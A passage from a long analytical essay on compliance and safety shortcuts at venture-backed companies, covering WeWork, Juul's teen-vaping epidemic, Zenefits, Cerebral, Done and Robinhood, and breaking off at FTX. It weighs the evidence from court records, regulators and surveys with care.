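WeWork's best-known safety problem became public two weeks after it withdrew the listing. In October 2019 it closed about 2,300 small booths for private calls in the United States and Canada. A member had complained of a smell and sore eyes, and tests found potentially high levels of formaldehyde, a chemical used in wood glues. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and can cause cancer after long exposure. WeWork believed about 1,600 booths had the problem and closed the other 700 while it tested them.

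WeWork blamed the booths' manufacturer. Opening offices so quickly may have left WeWork less time to check what it was buying, but nobody has shown that it ignored a known danger, and a slower company could have bought the same booths. In July 2026, WeWork committed to seeking a health rating for over 300 of its locations that covers air quality, according to the International WELL Building Institute's *WeWork Pursues WELL Coworking Rating Across Its Global Portfolio* (2026).

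### Does staying private hide misconduct?

Wansley, the co-author of *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argues that private companies can hide misconduct more easily because nobody makes money by exposing it. He summarises the argument in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns*. ("Unicorns" are private startups valued at more than $1bn.)

A short seller can profit from bad news about a listed company by borrowing its shares, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. Someone who sells a million borrowed shares at $30 and buys them back at $12 makes $18m before costs. This gives short sellers a reason to look for misconduct and publish what they find. Analysts and financial journalists have similar reasons to investigate, and managers who expect to be caught are less likely to misbehave, which also benefits customers and the public.

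Wansley's example is Nikola, an electric-truck company that went public in 2020. The short seller Nathan Anderson showed that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to make it look as if it was driving. The shares lost more than half their value, and the SEC and federal prosecutors began investigating.

Private companies' shares rarely trade, because the law limits resale and most companies restrict it further in their contracts. An employee or business partner who discovers misconduct therefore can't profit by betting against the company. Venture investors have little reason to speak up either, since they lose no more when a startup collapses in scandal than when it never finds customers.

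Wansley also points out that a startup needs only one willing investor. If nine firms think it is overpriced or dishonest and a tenth disagrees, the tenth sets the price and the others have no reason to publish their doubts. This describes WeWork in January 2019 well. When WeWork tried to go public, it had to persuade many investors at once, and it could not.

Investors read WeWork's prospectus and declined to buy shares. Short sellers played no part, since WeWork had no listed shares to bet against. The case therefore supports compulsory disclosure more directly than it supports trading as a check on companies. It also shows how a company can avoid that disclosure by staying private, as WeWork might have done for years if SoftBank had kept funding it.

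Wansley proposes making it easier for wealthy individuals and institutions to trade private shares. A company that let any shareholder resell would have to let all of them, which would stop founders from cashing out while everyone else was locked in. Companies whose shares traded widely would publish limited accounts. He accepts that nobody has yet established whether unicorns misbehave more than listed companies.

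Platt (2023), in *Unicorniphobia*, replies that traders could already have profited from exposing the fraud at Theranos, yet they did not expose it. They could have bet against Walgreens, Theranos's listed partner, or bought shares in LabCorp and Quest Diagnostics, the laboratory companies it threatened. Quest's chief executive even told investors in 2015 that Theranos was still drawing blood from veins for some tests.

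The objection is partly right, but those bets would have paid much less than a direct one. Theranos was a tiny part of Walgreens's business. If its collapse had cut Walgreens's share price by 1%, a $100m bet against Walgreens would have earned $1m, whereas the same bet against Theranos could have earned nearly $100m.

Platt also warns that more scrutiny could damage useful companies. Before it listed in 2018, the drug developer Moderna looked a lot like Theranos to an outsider. It was secretive, had no product on sale and had published little peer-reviewed research. Two years after listing, it had a highly effective Covid vaccine. It could not sell a vaccine until regulators had seen evidence from trials, and for patients that check mattered far more than whether its shares were publicly traded.

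### Frauds at listed companies

Listing on a stock exchange does not prevent fraud, and traders vary widely in how quickly they uncover it. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, listed in New York in May 2019. In January 2020 the short-selling firm Muddy Waters published an anonymous report based on more than 11,000 hours of video from Luckin's shops. The report suggested that the company was inventing sales. In April Luckin admitted that it had found fabricated transactions.

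The short seller Jim Chanos started betting against Enron, the American energy company, about a year before its bankruptcy in December 2001, but by then its accounting fraud was already several years old. Wirecard, a German payments company, survived for about five years after journalists and short sellers began questioning its accounts in 2015. In 2019 the German financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against its shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9bn of its cash probably did not exist.

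Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a major part in exposing the frauds, while investors, auditors and the SEC did less than their official roles would suggest. Those companies all faced the disclosure requirements and public trading that unicorns avoid.

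Volkswagen is a closer comparison for safety. The carmaker sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Like Uber's Greyball, the software fooled inspectors. Analysts followed Volkswagen closely, and its shares fell by about a third within days of American regulators revealing the deception in September 2015, so a trader who had found out first could have profited heavily. Engineers at West Virginia University, rather than traders, uncovered the excess pollution by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

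Short sellers also have no reason to expose harm that would not lower the share price. Uber's launches without permits were public knowledge for years, and investors kept raising the company's valuation as it expanded.

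## Juul and the rise in teenage vaping

WeWork's losses fell mainly on its investors, but Juul's early investors made a fortune while millions of teenagers used its e-cigarette. The San Francisco company launched the device, which looks like a USB stick, in June 2015 and had about three-quarters of the American e-cigarette market by November 2018. Shops could not legally sell it to anyone under 18, but teenagers' purchases still added to Juul's sales, so for its first few years the vaping that harmed them also raised the company's value.

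### Nicotine salts

An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales. Most early makers used free-base nicotine, which irritates the throat and so limits how strong the liquid can be. Juul added benzoic acid, which turns the nicotine into a much less harsh salt. *Effect of free-base and protonated nicotine on nicotine yield from electronic cigarettes* reports that other products then averaged 12 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, while salts let Juul use as much as 50. Other researchers put Juul's strength at 59, nearly five times the average. Jackler, a Stanford surgeon who leads a research group on tobacco advertising, told Congress in *The Role of the Company in the JUUL Teen Epidemic* (2019) that one Juul cartridge, or pod, delivers as much nicotine as a pack of 20 cigarettes, at half the price.

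In a randomised trial, *E-Cigarette Nicotine Delivery Among Young Adults by Nicotine Form, Concentration, and Flavor*, young adults who vaped tried both salt and free-base nicotine liquids. They rated the 5% salt above the 5% free-base on all five measures of how it felt. After vaping the salt as they liked for half an hour, they averaged 17.2 nanograms of nicotine per millilitre of blood, compared with about 15 from a cigarette.

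*Nicotine delivery and user reactions to Juul EU (20 mg/ml)* describes an earlier experiment in which the American version of Juul delivered nicotine much as a cigarette does, and faster than other e-cigarettes. The researchers thought it might therefore help more smokers to quit but also be more addictive. Juul suited smokers who found other e-cigarettes too weak, but the same pod also suited 15-year-olds who found cigarettes too harsh. European law has capped nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre since 2016, so Juul sold a weaker version in Europe.

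### From Pax Labs to Altria

Adam Bowen and James Monsees met as design students at Stanford and founded the company in 2007. The company, then called Pax Labs, raised about $47m from investors including Fidelity in the month it launched Juul. Juul Labs became a separate company in 2017. It raised $112m that December and $650m in July 2018, most of it from the investment firm Tiger Global.

Juul's sales rose 783% in the year to June 2018, according to Jackler's group. The July funding round valued the company at roughly $16bn. In December Altria, which sells Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, paid $12.8bn for 35% of Juul, valuing it at $38bn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Altria pays $12.8 bln for minority stake in e-cigarette company Juul*. Fortune's *Marlboro Maker Altria Makes Big Bet on E-Cigarettes With $12.8 Billion Stake* (2018) adds that Altria would get a third of the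 board seats once competition regulators approved.

Juul paid nearly all of Altria's money to its existing shareholders and employees. Early investors therefore got the large payout that a venture fund needs, only three and a half years after the launch and without selling the whole company or taking it public. The FDA and the Massachusetts attorney general were already investigating Juul's sales to minors. Altria took on much of the risk that the investigations would reduce Juul's value, and later lost almost its entire investment.

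### The launch campaign

Jackler's group collected Juul's advertising from June 2015 to November 2018, including 2,691 tweets, 187 Instagram posts and 171 marketing emails. The launch campaign, "Vaporized", showed fashionably dressed models in their twenties in poses that the researchers found more typical of teenagers. It ran on billboards in Times Square and in the youth magazine Vice. In its first year Juul also held at least 50 parties, usually with live music, and gave thousands of young people free devices and pods.

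After about six months the images became more restrained, but Juul continued to promote sweet flavours such as mango on social media. It paid people with large followings to recommend the product. It also paid reviewers 20% of the price when a reader bought a Juul through their link, and told them not to reveal the arrangement. Users' posts eventually far outnumbered the company's. Users had added about 250,000 posts with the #juul tag by November 2018, when Juul stopped promoting itself on social media, and the total doubled in the next eight months.

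Bowen said in 2019 that the Vaporized campaign had lasted less than six months and "had no impact upon sales". But in February 2016 Monsees boasted that Juul was the fastest-growing e-cigarette company in the world. Jackler thinks the campaign started a fad that teenagers then spread themselves. That is plausible, but a study of Juul's advertisements cannot measure how many teenagers started vaping because of them. The steepest growth in teenage use came two years after the campaign ended.

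Lawsuits made more documents public. Massachusetts alleged in February 2020 that Juul had rejected an agency's plan for a campaign aimed at adults and had bought advertising on websites for children and teenagers, including those of Nickelodeon and Seventeen magazine. It also alleged that Juul's online shop had sent orders to customers who registered with high-school email addresses. If so, its age checks were a safety shortcut, since a simple filter would have caught those addresses. Juul settled this case and most of the others without admitting wrongdoing.

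### Visits to schools

The House Oversight Committee's *Supplemental Memo for Hearing on “Examining JUUL’s Role in the Youth Nicotine Epidemic”* (2019) reports that Juul's Youth Prevention and Education department offered schools at least $10,000 to let Juul run sessions for pupils in class, at summer school or on Saturdays. Juul also paid $134,000 for a five-week summer camp for 80 children. A charter school recruited the children, from third grade (about eight years old) upwards. A campaigner from a parents' group testified that at one school session, with no teachers in the room, the presenter called the product "totally safe" and showed pupils how to use it.

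Democratic staff wrote the memo and concluded that Juul had deliberately targeted children. Juul said it had intended the sessions to discourage vaping and had ended them in 2018. The contracts for the camp and for a programme in Richmond, California, are consistent with that aim, because they describe health education and an alternative to suspension for pupils caught vaping. But cigarette companies had run similar programmes that health researchers found ineffective, and Juul's staff knew this. In spring 2018 they wrote to each other that their work seemed to duplicate those programmes and was "eerily similar".

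### What managers and directors knew

Juul's leaders said that teenage use had completely surprised them. A former manager told the New York Times that the company knew within months of the launch in 2015 that its product was becoming popular with underage users.

In November 2019 Reuters published a similar account that described an argument among the company's leaders. According to a former manager, Monsees and others wanted immediate action to reduce sales to teenagers. Some directors replied that the company was not to blame because it did not deliberately sell to teenagers. The manager recalled that "a lot of people had no problem with 500 percent year-over-year growth".

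The directors had also seen the launch campaign in advance. The main complaint in the combined federal lawsuits quotes an internal account of an early 2015 discussion in which board members remarked on how young the models looked but agreed that the images were effective. Monsees stepped down as chief executive that October. According to the complaint, three directors, including the early investors Nicholas Pritzker and Riaz Valani, then ran the company for months through an executive committee.

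The founders of Theranos and WeWork had enough votes to overrule everyone else, but Juul's investors had real power when the first warnings arrived. Founder control therefore cannot explain why Juul did so little. The evidence of what the investors knew is weaker than the evidence of their power, because much of it comes from plaintiffs and unnamed former staff, and no jury has decided whether it is accurate.

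### Teenage vaping year by year

The National Youth Tobacco Survey collects data on American students' nicotine use every year, usually in spring. The table below shows the share of high-school students who reported vaping at least once in the previous 30 days.

| Year | Vaped in past 30 days | Changes to the survey or the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | |
| 2012 | 2.8% | |
| 2013 | 4.5% | |
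| 2014 | 13.4% | |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Juul launched in June |
| 2016 | 11.3% | |
| 2017 | 11.7% | |
| 2018 | 20.8% | |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Questions named Juul for the first time |
| 2020 | 19.6% | |
| 2021 | 11.3% | Many pupils answered from home in the pandemic |
| 2022 | 14.1% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |
| 2025 | 7.1% | |

The first wave of teenage vaping, up to 2015, had almost nothing to do with Juul. The second began when Juul's sales rose sharply. Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues wrote in *Notes from the Field* that the 2018 rise in vaping was "likely" due to e-cigarettes shaped like a USB stick, such as Juul. They could not be more definite because the 2018 survey did not mention Juul, even in its list of example brands.

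That omission may also have made the 2018 total too low, because many teenagers talked about "juuling" and did not think of it as using an e-cigarette. In 2019 the survey moved from paper to tablets, mentioned Juul by name and included pictures of the devices. Wang, Gentzke and colleagues (2019), in *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students*, warn that these changes could have raised the estimate. Vaping clearly increased a lot between 2017 and 2019, but the survey data are not enough to determine exactly how much of the increase came in each year.

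In 2019, Juul was the usual brand of 59.1% of high-school students who vaped, according to *e-Cigarette Use Among Youth in the United States, 2019* (2019), an analysis of that year's survey. Those Juul users were about 16% of all high-school students, or 2.4 million people. Students who vaped but usually used something else made up about 11%, close to the total for all vapers in 2017. Juul therefore accounts for essentially the whole increase since 2017 if none of its users would have vaped without it, and for none of the increase if they would all have bought another brand. The true figure lies somewhere in between, but the survey cannot narrow the range because it samples different students each year.

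The decline in Juul use in 2020 shows that many teenagers were willing to switch brands. *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020* found that Juul's share of high-school vapers had dropped to 25.4%. The proportion of all high-school students who usually used Juul therefore fell from about 16% to 5%, while the proportion who vaped other brands rose from about 11% to 15%. *Notes from the Field* (Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of high-school vapers using disposable e-cigarettes jumped from 2.4% to 26.5% in the same year. Some of Juul's lost customers probably moved to disposables, but total vaping fell by nearly eight percentage points.

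The share of high-school students who had smoked a cigarette in the past month fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 8.1% in 2018, according to *Vital Signs* (Gentzke, Creamer and colleagues, 2019). Some teenagers who took up Juul might otherwise have smoked, which is more dangerous. But the share using any tobacco product, including e-cigarettes, rose from 19.6% in 2017 to 27.1% in 2018, so most of the new vapers that year were probably not replacing cigarettes.

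Even the latest figure is uncertain, partly because only 29.7% of those sampled took part in the 2025 survey, compared with 68.2% in 2018. *Urban-Rural and Demographic Differences in Substance Use Among High School Students* describes another federal survey, which found that 16.0% of high-school students were vaping in 2025, more than double the 7.1% in the table. Comparing years within one survey is safer than relying on any single number.

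### The FDA's delayed review

American regulators let Juul sell its product for years without reviewing it. The FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes in August 2016. Companies already selling them had until August 2018 to apply for permission, and could keep selling for up to another year while the agency reviewed their applications. In 2017 the FDA moved the deadline to 2022. Health groups sued, and a judge brought the deadline forward to 2020.

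The dates only partly support the many critics who blame this postponement for the rise in teenage vaping. Even under the original timetable, Juul could have stayed on sale until August 2019, after that spring's survey had recorded the peak. An earlier deadline would have forced the company to produce evidence about teenage use sooner, and might have made it more careful. The White House may have done more harm in 2016, when it removed from the FDA's rule a plan to take flavoured e-cigarettes off the market.

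*Regulation of E-Cigarettes in the United States* lists nicotine salts, design, marketing and good timing as possible reasons Juul did so much better than its rivals. Lax regulation applied to Juul and its rivals alike, so it is a better explanation for why nobody stopped Juul than for why teenagers chose it.

About nine in ten adult smokers started before they turned 18, so a nicotine company has a motive to attract young customers with or without venture funding. Cigarette companies had pursued them for decades without it. Investors' money let Juul expand faster than its own revenue would have allowed, and the prospect of a very large sale gave it a strong financial reason not to slow down.

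Under pressure from the FDA, Juul put a nicotine warning on the front of its packets in 2018, gave its flavours plainer names, and stopped selling fruit and dessert flavours in most shops, according to *Surveillance of U.S. Corporate Filings Provides a Proactive Approach*. It also resisted tighter rules. By early 2020 it had lobbied in 48 states and spent more than $4.5m fighting a ban on e-cigarette sales in San Francisco, the House Oversight Committee (2020) found.

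In February 2020 the FDA began enforcing its rules against flavoured pods, but it exempted menthol and disposable e-cigarettes. Just before that year's survey, Congress had also raised the age for buying tobacco products to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries, which investigators traced mainly to illicit cannabis vapes, had frightened many users. Because these changes came so close together, it is hard to say which one reduced teenage vaping.

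### Did Juul help adults stop smoking?

Juul said its mission was to improve the lives of the world's one billion adult smokers. Burning tobacco causes most of the harm from smoking, so a smoker who switches completely to an e-cigarette probably avoids much of it. Juul told Congress in January 2020 that switching meant "continuing to consume nicotine but from a different device". The congressional committee said that the company had not run clinical studies on whether Juul helped people quit, though it had pitched the product to at least eight Native American tribes. Under Juul's proposal, the Cheyenne River Sioux would have paid $5 for each $50 starter kit and given the kits to patients for free.

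There is good evidence that e-cigarettes can help smokers quit. In a 2019 British trial led by Peter Hajek, 18% of smokers who received a refillable e-cigarette had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those who received nicotine patches, gum or similar products. The trial did not use Juul, but Juul delivers nicotine more effectively than most refillable devices, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to work less well.

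Studies of Juul itself are harder to interpret. Company researchers followed about 18,000 adult smokers who had bought a Juul, and roughly half of those who responded after a year said they had not smoked in the previous month. But the study had no comparison group, people who buy an e-cigarette may already intend to quit, and those who go back to smoking may stop responding. A small trial published in 2020 randomly assigned smokers to receive Juul pods for six weeks. Their exposure to a major tobacco carcinogen fell much more than that of people who carried on smoking, although most of the Juul group still smoked some cigarettes.

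In 2025 Juul said that more than 2 million American adults had switched to its products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*. That is slightly fewer than the number of high-school students who usually used Juul in 2019 alone. Comparing these numbers isn't enough to weigh the benefits against the harms, because a middle-aged smoker who switches may gain years of life, while a teenager who vapes risks addiction and less certain long-term harm.

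Juul's customers were also much younger than its mission suggests. Kaplan, Cherukupalli and colleagues (2021), in *The youth e-cigarette epidemic*, estimated from a national survey in 2016–18 that 31% of Juul users were aged 12 to 17. Teenagers used it less heavily than adults. In 2019 they took 15.4% of puffs from Juul devices, and people aged 18 to 24 took 55.5%, according to Wang, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users*. Adults of 25 and over, who include most long-term smokers, took 29.1% of Juul puffs, compared with 66.9% of puffs from other brands.

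### The 2022 ban and the 2025 authorisation

The law requires the FDA to weigh the benefit to adults who smoke against the risk to everyone else, including teenagers. Juul applied in 2020 and submitted more than 110 studies. In June 2022 the FDA ordered it to stop selling all its products in the United States. The agency cited gaps and contradictions in the safety data, including data on chemicals that might leak from the pods, rather than teenage use.

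A court blocked the ban within a day, and the FDA suspended it the following month after Juul appealed. Even so, the company came close to filing for bankruptcy, according to ARY News' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025). The FDA withdrew the ban in June 2024 and reopened its review. Juul's products stayed on the market, though the FDA had not yet authorized them.

On 17 July 2025 the FDA authorised the device and its tobacco and menthol pods, each in 3% and 5% strengths. It cited new information from Juul and a two-year study that found high rates of adults switching completely from cigarettes, but said authorisation did not mean the products were safe. The American Lung Association (2025) said the decision risked more harm to young people. A letter published by the Office of Senator Dick Durbin asked how the FDA could justify menthol pods in a device without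 age verification when the agency had concluded that other flavoured e-cigarettes needed it.

By then most teenagers who vaped had moved on to other brands. *Nicotine and tobacco product use among US middle and high school students* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.1% of middle- and high-school vapers in 2025 used Geek Bar, a Chinese disposable that the FDA has not authorised, while 9.1% used Juul. Many of the newer brands copied Juul's high-strength nicotine salts.

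## Compliance shortcuts in insurance, health care and finance

Juul sold its e-cigarette for years before the FDA reviewed it. Insurance brokers, doctors and stockbrokers can rarely start that way, because the law requires them to hold a licence or carry out certain checks before they serve a customer. These requirements take time to meet, and a fast-growing startup has little to spare. The insurance broker Zenefits, the online prescribers Cerebral and Done, and the stockbroker Robinhood each took shortcuts in meeting them.

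### Zenefits and the 52 hours

Zenefits, founded in San Francisco in 2013, gave small businesses free software for payroll and other personnel work. If a business chose Zenefits as its health-insurance broker, the insurer paid Zenefits a monthly commission. Commissions made up more than 90% of its revenue, so the company depended on employees who could legally sell insurance.

In California, a new broker had to complete 52 hours of approved study, certify the hours under penalty of perjury, pass an exam and undergo a background check. The study and exam are meant to ensure that brokers understand what they sell, and the background check helps keep out people with a history of fraud. To sell to customers in another state, a broker also needed a licence there, which usually meant filling out a form but not taking a second exam.

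In June 2013 Parker Conrad, the co-founder and chief executive of Zenefits, gave some of his managers a small program he had written, which staff called the macro. It kept the timer that counted study hours in the online course running whether or not anyone was at the computer. The SEC (2017) found that about 100 employees received instructions for using it. Zenefits and Conrad settled the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings. Managers helped repair the macro when it stopped working. In summer 2014 Conrad told the head of sales that staff should no longer use it, but neither of them told anyone else, and new employees were still receiving it in late 2015.

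The macro did not skip any of the course or answer its quizzes, and employees still had to pass the exam. Conrad had studied for more than 52 hours using other materials. If all 100 employees had skipped every hour, Zenefits would have saved 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. That is very little for a company that grew to almost 1,500 employees. Zenefits mainly gained speed, since each new salesperson could take the exam about a week earlier.

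Selling without a licence was more common. Some new employees passed the exam and started talking to customers while the state was still checking their backgrounds, which could take months. Zenefits was selling in all 50 states by the start of 2014, but it did not tell its sales team to get out-of-state licences until January 2015, or its renewals staff until that December. BenefitsPRO (2016) reported that in California, employees without the required licence handled at least 1,994 of the 8,118 policies Zenefits sold between January 2014 and November 2015, or about one in four. As part of the remedy, Zenefits changed its sales software in June 2015 so that salespeople could not close a deal in a state where they had no licence.

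Conrad had said publicly that Zenefits was on track for $100m in revenue, according to Business Insider's *Zenefits founder Parker Conrad will pay $500,000 to settle SEC charges*. In May 2015 the company raised $500m at a valuation of $4.5bn. In the contract, Zenefits told investors that some staff "may have" sold insurance in states where they were not yet licensed. It had established a month earlier, while answering questions from Washington State regulators, that several employees had done so.

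One investor asked how many employees had lacked licences and what the penalties might be. Zenefits replied that it was "above 90% compliance" and that past violations might cost $5,000 to $10,000. If that estimate was per state, the total for 40 states would have been at most $400,000. At least 40 regulators eventually imposed a total of more than $11m in penalties, although they suspended about a third of it. The investor asked the right question but accepted the company's own answer, as several Theranos investors did.

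The violations became public because of journalists. In November 2015 Zenefits learned that a news report about its licences was coming and notified regulators across the country. During the internal review that followed, a senior manager told the company's lawyers about the macro. Conrad resigned in February 2016, the month the macro became public.

California's $7.2m penalty included $4m for using the macro to evade the study hours and $3m for licensing violations, according to the California Department of Insurance. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Zenefits Settles with California Insurance Regulators*, reported that Zenefits might pay only $3.7m if it continued to follow the rules. California fined Zenefits more for the macro than for the unlicensed sales, even though the macro probably put customers at less risk. This is possibly because the macro's only purpose was to evade a rule, while many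 of the unlicensed sales came from neglect. The investors reached their own settlement, which gave them a larger share of the company at the expense of Conrad and the other holders of founders' and common stock.

### Cerebral's prescribing targets

American law allows clinicians to prescribe controlled drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose. Stimulants such as Adderall are an established treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but they can be addictive and can worsen psychosis and bipolar disorder. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a California teenager who died after buying painkillers online, also requires at least one in-person examination before a clinician prescribes a controlled drug remotely.

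The government waived the in-person examination during the Covid pandemic so that patients could get treatment from home. It has extended the waiver four times, most recently to 31 December 2026, according to the National Law Review. The waiver allowed Cerebral and Done to prescribe stimulants by video. But without the examination, patients depended more on the judgement of the clinician on the call, and both companies put pressure on that judgement.

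Cerebral has sold monthly subscriptions for online mental health care since 2019. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the pandemic, according to Healthcare Dive. In December 2021, an investment led by SoftBank, WeWork's largest backer, valued it at $4.8bn. A first appointment lasted 30 minutes, and most clinicians were contractors who earned $35 to $45 a visit.

In November 2024 Cerebral admitted a detailed set of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2024), under which prosecutors agreed not to charge the company if it met certain conditions. No court tested these facts, but Cerebral promised not to contradict them.

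Cerebral's chief executive at the time believed that patients who received a prescription stayed subscribed longer. In spring 2021 he learned that the share of medication patients who received a prescription after their first visit had fallen from 95% to 91%. He made returning it to 95% the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY". The percentage was based on all patients on a medication plan, including those who wanted time to think, did not need a drug, or were looking for drugs to misuse. The chief medical officer told colleagues that there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, and some executives knew that no medical research supported the 95% target.

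Managers called clinicians with low prescribing rates, discussed disciplining or dismissing them, and offered bonuses to supervisors whose teams prescribed more. Even so, many clinicians evidently kept using their own judgement. The prescribing rate had fallen to about 83% by December 2021 and did not recover, and only two supervisors earned the bonus, $1,500 each.

A second target, for stimulants, had more effect. In October 2021 Cerebral's executives found that ADHD patients were 5% to 8% more likely to stay if they received a controlled drug instead of another ADHD medicine. About half of the company's patients with only ADHD were then taking a stimulant, and the chief executive wanted nearly all of them to take one. Over the next few months staff emailed more than 500 clinicians and asked them to reconsider the treatment of over 1,700 patients. By Cerebral's own count, 240 of 800 patients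 it flagged in one month received medication they would not otherwise have had.

Some of those 240 patients may have been better off, since stimulants are generally the first treatment for adults who have only ADHD. Cerebral described the campaign as an improvement in quality. But clinicians had warned managers that many patients might not have ADHD, and Cerebral did not consult its board of outside experts in psychology and psychiatry before trying to raise either number.

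Cerebral's payments also favoured stimulants. Clinicians are supposed to check a state database before prescribing a controlled drug, to see whether the patient is already getting it elsewhere. Cerebral paid $10 for this check if the patient had ADHD and nothing otherwise. Nurses who covered for absent clinicians earned $25 for each controlled prescription and $10 for any other. Cerebral also had thousands of duplicate patient accounts. At least one patient used duplicate accounts to get stimulants from several clinicians after staff had flagged that person for misusing the drugs.

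In March 2022, while the Wall Street Journal was preparing an article, several senior managers at the telehealth company Cerebral wrote to its chief executive that "Clinical quality and ethics are not factored into decisions". Cerebral dismissed him in May and stopped prescribing any controlled drugs in October. It forfeited $3.65m, roughly what prosecutors thought it had earned from the extra stimulant prescriptions. Prosecutors also set a fine of $2.9m but deferred it because Cerebral could not afford to pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*.

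### Done and the 30-second refill

Done Global, another San Francisco company, focused on ADHD and charged patients about $79 a month. A jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, on 18 November 2025, according to the DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2025). The jury found both guilty of conspiring to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also found Ruthia He guilty of conspiring to obstruct justice.

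Done limited first visits to half the length of a typical examination and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe a stimulant. After that, patients rarely needed an appointment, because the software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill and a clinician signed it. According to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026), Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds, and dismissed others who would not take part. Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 patients without examining any of them or opening their records. Some patients went years without an appointment. Refills continued while patients were held in psychiatric hospitals against their will, and in some cases after they had died.

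Done spent more than $40m on social media advertising, some of which encouraged people with other problems to think they had ADHD. Prosecutors said the aim was to reach a valuation above $1bn by signing up as many subscribers as possible. They presented this as the defendants' own plan, and their account of the trial mentions no investor who pushed for it. The case is therefore good evidence that the prospect of a huge valuation can tempt a founder, but not that a board applied pressure.

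Three mothers testified that they had begged Done to stop prescribing to their children and that the company had ignored them. Staff had also warned managers about the law. Ruthia He told employees who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested.

In *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case*, Winkler (2025) writes that the Wall Street Journal began reporting in 2022 that Done's clinicians felt pressure to prescribe. Large pharmacy chains then began refusing Done's prescriptions. Done falsely told them that it had strong safeguards, and its founder, Ruthia He, set up a second company to get around the refusals. After a grand jury demanded documents, she deleted files, told staff to delete others, and moved their conversations to apps with disappearing messages.

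On 7 July 2026 a federal judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1m. At the hearing, a woman said that her brother had died after a Done clinician misdiagnosed him and he relapsed (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine*). The jury had not decided what caused his death. A grand jury also indicted Done Global in December 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*). Those charges are allegations and are separate from the two convictions.

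### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood, a California brokerage, let customers trade from a phone without paying commission. Most of its revenue came from trading firms that paid to handle its customers' orders, according to Seward & Kissel's *FINRA Settles with Robinhood for Record Fine*. Robinhood therefore earned more when customers traded more.

In December 2017 it began to offer options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date. A buyer can lose everything they paid for an option within days, and a seller can lose much more than they were paid. Brokers therefore have to check a customer's finances and experience before approving them to trade options.

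Robinhood used software that its staff called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options. FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers, found that the bots often accepted answers that were inconsistent or made no sense, and that senior staff barely supervised them. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who failed its own criteria or whose answers should have prompted questions. It later had people review 500 applications a week, but according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, they checked only whether the bots were working as designed, not whether the applicants should be trading options.

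Checks on customers' identities were just as weak. During one period, a single manager approved more than half of 5.5 million new accounts. At ten seconds each, those approvals would have taken nearly four years of full-time work.

Robinhood's bots approved people quickly without rejecting contradictory answers. Automation itself was not the problem, since software can apply a rule more consistently than a tired employee. A bot that did reject such answers might have protected customers better than a hurried human would.

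FINRA also found that Robinhood had misled millions of customers on matters including their cash balances and whether they could trade with borrowed money. With options, even a correct balance can be alarming. Suppose a customer promises to buy 1,000 shares at $50 if asked, and protects herself by buying the right to sell them at $45. She cannot lose more than $5,000, but if she has to buy the shares first, her account may show a debt of $50,000 until she sells them.

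In June 2020 a Robinhood customer took his own life. He wrote in a note that he did not understand how he had traded with borrowed money, because he believed he had turned that feature off. Robinhood had shown him incorrect negative cash balances. FINRA described the error and the death together but did not find that the error had caused the death.

Three months earlier, on 2 and 3 March, Robinhood's app and website had shut down while share prices were swinging violently. Customers could not buy or sell, and some lost tens of thousands of dollars. Robinhood had an emergency plan but did not use it, because the plan covered only events that affected its offices.

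Customers noticed Robinhood's outages at once, but other failures were harder for FINRA to see. Between January 2018 and December 2020, Robinhood failed to report tens of thousands of written complaints to FINRA, including complaints about misleading information and lost money.

In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57m and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6m, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings. The total was about 7% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue of $959m, and the company listed on the stock market a month later. By 2023 it had changed its app and customer support, partly because the settlement required it to, according to *Consent Order Robinhood Financial LLC* (2023), a settlement with California's financial regulator.

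### FTX's missing accounts

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, had hardly any system of checks to get round. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, and by January 2022 investors valued it at $32bn. They included the venture firm Sequoia Capital, SoftBank, and Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore.

A company that holds customers' money should keep it separate from its own. FTX promised customers in its terms of service that their deposits still belonged to them. But it let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, borrow those deposits almost without limit.

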